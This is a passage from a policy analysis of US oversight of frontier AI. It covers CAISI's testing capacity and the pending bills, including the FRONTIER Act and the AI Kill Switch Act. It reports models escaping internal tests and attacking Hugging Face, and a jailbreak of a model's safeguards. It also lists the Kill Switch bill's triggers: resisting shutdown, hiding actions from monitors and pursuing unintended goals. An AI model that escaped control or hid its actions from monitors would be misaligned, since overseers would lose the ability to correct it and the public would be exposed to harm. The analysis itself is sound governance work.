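That workload does not look impossible for CAISI, which completed more than 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month, though some may have been quick checks. A full review of a frontier model has to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the model's safeguards, and each needs different specialists. A center with only one good biologist may finish one review late if it starts two at once.

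The windows also omit CAISI's work in June evaluating Chinese models, which it can test only after release, and checking Anthropic's repairs. Between June 26 and June 30, the center was working on three companies' models at once, examining the new safeguards for Fable 5, testing GPT-5.6 during the limited preview, and assessing GLM-5.2.

CAISI finished all three jobs by July 9, so no review is publicly known to have missed its deadline because CAISI had too few testers. Whether it skipped anything to finish on time is unknown, because it published no report on GPT-5.6 or on Anthropic's repairs.

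Developers could reduce the overlap by giving access for less time. With one-week windows, only Astra and Opus 5.5 could have overlapped, but testers would have had a week to do work that took CAISI 22 days for GLM-5.2. More staff would help with both problems, because several teams could test different risks in parallel.

### Acting heads and lost expertise

An acting official can generally sign whatever a permanent one could, so Raman can make an agreement with a developer on CAISI's behalf, but the next director might not keep to it. Suppose Raman promises Larkspur, the fictional company, that only CAISI staff will see its model Heron. A new director could decide a month later to share the results with the White House. Larkspur could cite a written agreement, but an oral assurance about how officials will use their discretion might not last.

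There is no public evidence that a developer has refused to cooperate because CAISI had only an acting head. OpenAI put Astra through the voluntary review less than two months after Fall resigned. A permanent leader would not guarantee prompt decisions. In Just Security, the former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, but that the results then sat for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. CAISI published its report on DeepSeek's models on September 30 of that year.

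That delay is the best-documented example of leadership holding up CAISI's work. The testers had done their part quickly, so having more of them would not have helped. An acting director who also runs a $1.85 billion agency might be even slower, though nobody has shown that Raman has delayed anything.

The loss of expertise is easier to document than its effects. The Associated Press reports departures at CAISI, and Axios described Lind's planned departure as a loss of technical knowledge for the White House. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the government has too few experts to brief policymakers often or in much depth. For example, it says nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

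CAISI's published work shows no obvious decline. Its detailed report on GLM-5.2 came out in the week before Fall's resignation. But the public reports are limited evidence, because they cover open-weight models that CAISI could examine for as long as it liked, and a center losing staff might keep up its public work while cutting back on tests that outsiders never see.

### Pressure on findings

Some critics fear that White House officials will alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that an official has changed a test result. There is much better evidence that officials have influenced which results the public sees. Cairncross and others ordered the June pause, and the GLM-5.2 report left out the propaganda findings that the administration's own plan had called for.

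Neither decision proves bad intent. Officials feared that criminals could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on such a model could help them do so. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting around a safeguard, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to withhold a finding that a Chinese chatbot repeats Beijing's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

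The June decision against Anthropic suggests a different danger, that officials ignore the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Fall was briefed on the model and that his office seems to have tested it days before the withdrawal. It concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. Kessler's July testimony suggests that CAISI played a larger part. The test results could help settle this, but they are not public.

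A published record would make pressure easier to detect. CAISI could post a one-page summary within a week of finishing each review, giving the date, the risks tested and the overall conclusion. Officials who wanted a softer conclusion would then have to change it before publication, in front of the staff who did the tests. A company whose model did well could also use the summary to show that.

### The case for working closer to the White House

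Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House could make their findings harder to ignore. If Transformer's account of June is right, the center's main problem then was a lack of access to the people making the decision. An official who works for Kratsios can tell him directly whether a jailbreak is minor or serious before Lutnick signs a letter. The White House gave a similar reason for the move, citing coordination problems.

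Supporters also told the Associated Press that the center might gain prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios said in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and OpenAI has asked policymakers to fund and strengthen it. But Congress sets the appropriation, which remained at $10 million in November. The move might make Congress less willing to increase it, because Democrats will control the Senate in January and may not want to fund a testing center that reports informally to Trump's staff.

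The NSA could make up for some of CAISI's shortages. It has far more money, cleared staff and long experience of attacking and defending computer systems. Budd's letter praises the NSA's expertise and recommends that the two agencies work together. But the NSA's mandate under the June order covers only hacking, so its staff would not replace CAISI specialists in biology or chemistry. Most of its work is also secret, so researchers outside government would have even less to learn from.

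OpenAI and Anthropic both sent technical staff to Washington in June to help. Developers know their models best, so their help saves testers time learning how a model works. But a CISA official told Sabin that the turnover could lead the administration to "cede the narrative back to the companies". CAISI and the NSA could reject Anthropic's first fix in June only because they had staff who could check it.

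## Bills in Congress that would name an enforcer

More money and a permanent director would help CAISI test more models, but only Congress could give it the power to stop a release. Several members of Congress have written bills that would give a federal agency that power or a weaker one. Anthropic has circulated its own bill. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### Why mandatory review needs a statute

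If the Commerce Department required every frontier model to get its approval before release, a developer would sue, and the court would ask which law allows this. The department could cite export-control law, which covers foreign access, or the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports, but neither mentions approving a product for sale to Americans.

The major questions doctrine makes it risky to base an AI licensing system on an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to push power companies from coal toward cleaner sources. The Court held that such an important policy needed clear authorization from Congress, and that the clause was too vague to provide it. Licensing one of the country's largest industries would almost certainly count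 as a major question too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval. Just Security reaches the same conclusion about the June executive order.

A statute can also settle matters that an executive order leaves to whoever is in office, including the agency's deadlines, the developer's right to a hearing, funding and how courts review a decision. Mark and Scher see little danger that approval rules would violate due process, but they advise Congress to spell out what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, if the law provides that a model "shall" be approved once it passes a test, a developer with a passing score has a much stronger claim than one whose release depends on an official's judgment.

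They are more worried that rulemaking would be too slow. Agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. Some of the bills give an agency 180 days to do this. In the 180 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra. A rule about the abilities of particular models could be out of date by the time it took effect.

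### Whether approval would be a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterward. American courts rarely allow one. Mandatory approval would raise this problem only if releasing a model counts as speech, and no court has decided whether it does.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which people write and other programmers can read, but not its weights, which are numbers produced by training. They think it probably also protects text that people create with a model, much as it protects what they write with any other tool. The model itself would have no speech rights.

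The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, about an encryption program called Snuffle that its author could not publish without an export license. A federal district court ruled that the software was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend speech protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher stress that it is not binding precedent.

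If a court treated a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect that approval rules would survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, meaning a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend because it would be a "classic" prior restraint, which requires the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

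The Supreme Court described the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Court required that the board hold up a film only for a short, fixed time, that it go to court itself and prove its case, and that the court decide quickly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required less of permit systems that do not depend on what the speaker wants to say.

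An AI law could regulate what a model does or the content it produces. A test of whether a model can break into a server measures what the model does. A rule about which biology questions it may answer is closer to judging content, even though its purpose is safety. If officials withheld approval because a chatbot criticized the president, a court would easily find a First Amendment violation. The Center for American Progress fears that the current secret process could hide demands of this kind. A statute that limited officials to listed dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, would make such demands easier to challenge.

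### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week as the June executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft opens with a title on governing frontier AI, whose provisions the Congressional Research Service describes as rules on transparency, assessment and security testing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft also covers workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards.

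A bipartisan draft AI bill would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group told the outlet that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower and tougher bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill is still "a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached".

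The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Developers would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time they release it, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.

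The bill's strictest rules apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates would cover about five companies. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization" that could see its unredacted records at any time. These evaluators would judge whether the company's controls are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not require their approval before launch. If they find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

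The Secretary could enforce the bill by suspending or restricting a model. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

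Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company, is one of the giants, and its evaluator reports that Heron gives dangerous help with a pathogen. The Secretary could respond as follows:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary issues a provisional order, and Larkspur has to obey at once. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
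- **By day 10:** Larkspur can ask for a hearing. The Secretary has 30 days to decide and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **By day 45:** The provisional order ends unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one, which needs a written finding of fact.
- **After a final order:** The restriction lasts up to 90 days and can continue only on a new finding. Larkspur can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

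Until there is a final order, a court can hear only constitutional challenges to the Act or the Secretary's authority. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before the company got a hearing decision or could challenge the order in court on other grounds. But Anthropic would have received a description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The Secretary would not have had to publish the order, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

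The Secretary's order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary could therefore act on a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. Neither the June executive order nor export controls are designed for that situation. The Secretary can also restrict one feature or group of users without cutting off access for everyone else.

Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and an individual who willfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General would bring the cases. Violating ordinary reporting and evaluation duties would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, which state attorneys general could also pursue.

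One clause, a direct response to what happened in June, would make the Act the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop any other attempt. Commerce might try to avoid this by claiming another reason, such as access by Chinese intelligence, and a judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

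The bill would also have weakened Anthropic's defense that rival models could find the same software flaws. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so Anthropic could not have met the exception by pointing to GPT-5.5. Commerce would still have had to explain how a few software flaws could lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

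The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing would not be covered. The bill also has no section funding the Under Secretary's office, which would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days and license the evaluators. If that money came out of existing budgets, the office would compete for funds with CAISI, which already gets only $10 million a year.

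### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced this bill in July, the week news of the Hugging Face attack broke. It deals with stopping a model that has already misbehaved, so it does not provide for testing before release.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the system and offers it to others, for example as an online service. The company would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder step after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

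The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behavior that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify. A jailbreak like the one Amazon reported would probably not qualify, because the model did what its user asked.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover the attack that drew attention to it. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were undergoing internal tests when they escaped. The government could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill also requires that the company has made the technology available to others, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover an unreleased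 model. Congress could fix both problems by adding a sentence that covers escapes from tests.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the request would be automatically denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in effect while the Secretary considered the request. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The penalty for ignoring an order could reach $20 million a day, and the limit for other violations would be $2 million. The bill provides no funding and would not change state AI safety laws.

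The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. CISA's vacancies would also be a practical problem.

### The Senate proposals

On September 29, the day the companies signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent for another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Unanimous consent is a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The objection did not defeat the bill, and Warner promised to keep trying.

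Warner had introduced another bill in July, the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061). Its title differs from that of the bill Cruz stopped, so its terms may differ too. S. 5061 would make the voluntary access in the June executive order mandatory. Developers would have to register their frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the fine for refusing would be at least $100,000 for each day the model stays available.

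The U.S. Senate text (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This avoids the problem with counting computing operations, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until someone has tested it. A board at NIST would deal with AI risk. However, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the government would not have to approve the model, and that the company would not have to fix anything the NSA found. A large company might also choose to pay $100,000 a day rather than share its weights.

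Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a stricter condition a year earlier. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program for advanced AI. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 2938*, nobody could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer had followed the program's rules on taking part. As summarized, the bill would require developers to take part in the tests but would not require them to pass. Violations would cost $1 million a day, and the ban would cover open-source releases. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

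A third effort never produced a public text. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, worked on it with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Semafor (2026) reported that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft under negotiation in the Senate in mid-September would have made companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

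The senators could not agree on how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 29 their talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz blocked Warner's bill the same day, so the Senate left for the campaign without acting on that bill or any proposal from the talks.

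### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no government license under the bill. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

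Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Narrowing the effect on state laws would answer only one of the objections, because the proposal could still leave evaluators unlicensed and the government without power to act first.

In a letter to the Senate a month before the leak, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Public Citizen and Consumer Reports asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act meets most of the first two demands, at least for the largest companies, but not the third.

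Anthropic has an obvious interest in the court requirement, since Commerce had shut down its best models four months earlier without presenting anything to a judge. That interest does not make the idea wrong, and any developer, including one on better terms with officials, would have reason to want the same protection.

The table compares the proposals whose main terms are public. It leaves out the Great American AI Act, whose sponsors later proposed the FRONTIER Act.

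| Proposal | What triggers it | Who examines | Who could stop a model | Penalties and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations; a stop order also needs an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators licensed by Commerce, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | Up to $10 million a day; ordinary court review after a final order; overrides some state laws; no funding |
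| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident involving a large commercial system | Nobody before release | The Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | Up to $20 million a day; appeals court review; keeps state safety laws; no funding |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July) | Dangerous capabilities | The NSA, for at least 21 days | Nobody | At least $100,000 a day for refusing access |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The Energy Department | The law itself bars release until the developer takes part | $1 million a day; ends after seven years |
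| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, to block a model | Evaluators without a federal license | A court, at the government's request | Overrides some state laws, in wording Anthropic promised to revise |

### Agency first or court first

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let the government stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ on whether a judge has to agree first.

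Suppose Larkspur's evaluator reports the problem with Heron late on a Friday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could take Heron offline that night, and Larkspur would lose business while it contested the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge first, and Heron would stay online until they did. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short if the government had its evidence ready.

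In June it probably did not, because officials had only had about a day to examine Amazon's report. A judge would have asked what the jailbreak let the model do that other models could not. That would have protected Anthropic if the danger was small, but it could have left a dangerous model online if officials were right and needed another week to prove it.

The delay matters most for open-weight models, because a court order cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The government would need to go to court before such a model is released, and the reported terms of Anthropic's draft don't guarantee that it would know about the model in time.

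If a model is speech, the *Freedman* rules favor Anthropic's approach. They require the government to go to court, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves that to the developer and postpones most lawsuits for up to 45 days. Congress could reduce the legal risk by letting the Secretary act alone for a few days and then requiring a judge's approval. The Center for American Progress wants temporary powers with judicial review and mandatory disclosure, and suggests possibly letting Congress override a restriction as well.

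Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would hire its own evaluator, which would give evaluators a reason to be lenient to keep the client. Licensing is meant to counter this. The Under Secretary would have to check that an evaluator is independent of the industry and revoke its license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had warned about the problem and the company ignored the advice.

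The threat of losing a license is especially important because the bill shields licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person can prove willful misconduct. In a system without licenses, like Anthropic's, a lax evaluator could lose its reputation, but no official could remove it from the market.

Licensing evaluators also has drawbacks. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and many of their experts have worked for the developers, so a strict independence rule could leave too few evaluators. An Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary could also favor friendly evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report on the market every year, which would make these problems easier to spot but would not prevent them.

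### What would happen to state laws

In a policy framework published in March, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt, or override, state laws. It proposed barring states from regulating AI development at all, while letting them keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, which is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary.

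The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the bill is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The preemption has no end date, whereas the preemption in the June draft was limited to three years.

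The preemption section has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and get their first audits. A state might therefore lose the power to enforce its law months before the federal duties replacing it took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal rule applied.

Developers have a reasonable case for a single standard, because a model released in California is usually available in New York the same day. The advocates argue that a weak federal law would be worse than the state laws it replaced. Much depends on whether Congress pays for enforcement, since a federal office with no staff may do less than state officials who have a budget, even if the federal law is stronger.

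### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for them, with a few races missing. The law firm dates its count to two days before the vote, evidently by mistake, so the exact numbers may be off.

On those figures, Democrats could pass a bill in the House alone but would need at least five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. They would also fall far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as the FRONTIER Act, therefore still has a better chance than one written by Democrats alone.

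All of the bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. In early December they stood as follows:

- **FRONTIER Act:** LegiScan's September record had it before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since July 23.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** Lieu and Moran had introduced it, but it had not become law.
- **Warner's bills:** The July bill had not become law, and the other had failed to pass by unanimous consent.
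- **Hawley's bill:** The Senate had sent it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill a year later.
- **Great American AI Act and Anthropic's draft:** Both were proposals that nobody had formally introduced under those terms.

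Committee control may change more than the numbers do. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, is in line to replace him. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles for AI legislation that she published in October. They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If Cantwell became chair, Cruz could still object to a shortcut like Warner's, but he could no longer decide which bills the committee considers.

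Some Democrats want to move quickly. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii argues that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

Congress can begin oversight without a new law or the president's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to ask what CAISI now tests, how its mission has changed, and whether the loss of leaders and staff has affected its independence. It also expects questions about staff cuts at CISA. Companies will probably have to explain how they test models before release and whether they have kept their voluntary promises.

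Congress could also ask for the August framework. The Freedom of Information Act exemptions that the government used against Protect Democracy do not let it withhold records from Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege or fight a subpoena in court, which might take months. But a committee could also call developers to testify, since they have attended the meetings and seen the framework.

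## Arguments over which body should hold the authority

The bills in Congress differ on who, if anyone, could block a model's release. Part of the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. People who worry mostly that a dangerous model will reach the public because no official can stop it tend to want a regulator, while those who worry mostly that an official will block a safe model for political reasons would rather keep testing voluntary.

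### Voluntary testing at CAISI

A month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) made the main case for a voluntary system in *Kicking the Tires*. They proposed that early tests at CAISI trigger help for defenders without affecting the model's launch. If CAISI found that a model could endanger hospitals or election offices, it would tell CISA. The CISA director could then use the government's Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for security checks, malware analysis and network protection at public and private organizations.

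Ball and Frazier think companies would agree to the test because a refusal could look terrible later. If a developer skipped it and released a model with strong hacking abilities days before an election, the losing side could blame the model for the result, and the developer would have no test results to cite in its defense.

Ball and Frazier also doubt that existing law lets the president demand more. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand reports, but they read the act's power to collect information, in Title VII, mainly as a way to find weak points in supply chains, which doesn't easily extend to making a company hand over a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) takes a broader view of Title VII and asks the White House to use it to make developers report on hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear risks.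 It also asks the White House to reserve federal contracts for developers that have completed an evaluation and received approval.

The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that a company may be reckless, answer to a foreign adversary or change its mind about cooperating. Ball and Frazier reply that developers have a good reason to take part, since a short voluntary test may prevent a mandatory one.

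That incentive looks weaker after June. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it still lost the model three days after the launch. The plan for helping defenders also has a legal problem, because the CISA director has to find that a "specific significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but a cautious lawyer might tell the director to wait for an actual attack, since a release is not one.

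Frazier himself soon looked to Congress. After Trump called off the first signing ceremony, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) still supported voluntary review in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, but warned that without a settled process the White House would improvise one under pressure and overreach. The Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models 17 days later, although it was responding to a reported jailbreak rather than the attack they had in mind.

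### The NSA and other security agencies

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to get early access to advanced models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. NSA staff may know which flaws foreign spies are already using, so they can judge better than most outsiders whether a model would let an enemy do anything new.

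A government threshold also suits hacking better than other risks because hacking ability is easier to measure. The NYU Stern Center notes that a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and a model either exploits it or fails. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon.

Giving intelligence agencies early access to a model is not a safety review. Tech Policy Press argues that a model given first to the NSA becomes part of one country's intelligence apparatus, while the public learns nothing new about its dangers. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to keep using a security flaw that a hospital needs to patch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, objects that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics.

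The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to open the process somewhat. The Pentagon would bring in federally funded research centers, which outside organizations run for the government, to check the evaluation standards, giving the NSA competent reviewers to catch its errors. NIST would publish criteria for early access based on an organization's function, so that a water utility, for example, could argue that it qualified.

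Supporters can also answer that Congress oversees the NSA through its intelligence committees, including the one Himes sits on, which can examine classified work. But the committees can't tell a developer or a hospital much about what they find, and they don't choose the agency's leaders. The Brennan Center says the NSA's leadership was purged for political reasons in 2025.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a secret benchmark lets officials favor some companies over others, but think the hacking threat justifies that risk. Their position is easier to accept if the NSA only tests models. The agency's expertise is a good reason to have it assess how well a model can hack, but a much weaker reason to let it decide which products Americans can buy, especially when the concern is biological risks or a model that escapes control.

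### An approval regulator modeled on the FDA

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Posner, who directs the NYU Stern Center, argued in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* that no federal agency had the authority to set limits on such a technology. California and New York make developers disclose what their frontier models can do, but regulators there cannot pause a release or require a fix. Hassett also compared AI models to drugs in May, when he said models should be released "after they've been proven safe", quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026).

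Requiring that models be proven safe before release would shift work from officials to developers. At present, officials have to notice that a model is dangerous and find a law that lets them act. A drug company, by contrast, has to prove its case to the FDA before it can sell a drug. AI Now Institute (2024) considers this one of the FDA's great achievements. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Developers don't fully understand their models either, and an approval rule might make them spend more on studying them before launch.

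In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes requiring an independent evaluator to decide before each frontier launch whether the model is safe to release. A model that failed would stay off the market. Sexton would also give people who defend critical infrastructure access first and put a time limit on any decision to block a model.

The main objection is that review would take too long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that models are often replaced within 10 to 15 months, while the FDA's standard target for a new drug application is 10 months, so a model that waited that long would be nearly obsolete at launch. The essay adds that people would meanwhile go without benefits such as help with reading medical scans or finding security flaws. Sexton concedes that the FDA can be even slower, citing a sunscreen ingredient that it approved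 in June 2026, years after Europe and Asia began using it.

Most supporters of review respond by proposing a short deadline for it. The FDA has worked under deadlines since the 1990s, and researchers have argued for almost two decades about whether those deadlines made drugs less safe.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by set deadlines. In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether these deadlines affected drug safety. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. If the deadline made no difference to the quality of the review, the two groups should have had similar safety records.

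The groups of drugs had different safety records. The table shows the share of each group that later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The figures come from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| Version of the study | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
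|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008, with corrected data | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

Carpenter corrected the data after the FDA found mistakes. He admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The ratio between the groups was nearly five before the correction and three after it. The groups are small, with about 13 drugs in the first and 11 in the second, so a few missing warnings can change the percentages a good deal.

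In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that decisions pile up just before deadlines, and again linked tight timing to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new data set had several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. One possibility is that a difficult drug takes longer to review, so the decision tends to come near the deadline, and the drug may be riskier however carefully the FDA examines it. Both sides had already taken positions in the dispute, as Nardinelli was the FDA economist who wrote the agency's 2008 reply.

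The evidence that decisions bunch together is firmer than the evidence that haste caused the safety problems, which is still disputed. A 30-day deadline for AI models would leave much less spare time than a ten-month one, and an agency would probably make nearly all its decisions in the last few days. The consequences of missing the deadline therefore matter. A drug does not go on sale just because the FDA misses its target date, whereas the June executive order does not require a developer to wait for unfinished tests. A statute could allow one short extension and require testers to list what they had not checked.

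The comparison with drugs has other flaws. A drug is a fixed compound that the FDA approves for stated uses, but the NYU Stern Center accepts that a model's behavior depends on how people fine-tune it, what they ask it and which other systems they connect to it. The center's argument for mandatory review is strongest for hacking, where the tests are most advanced.

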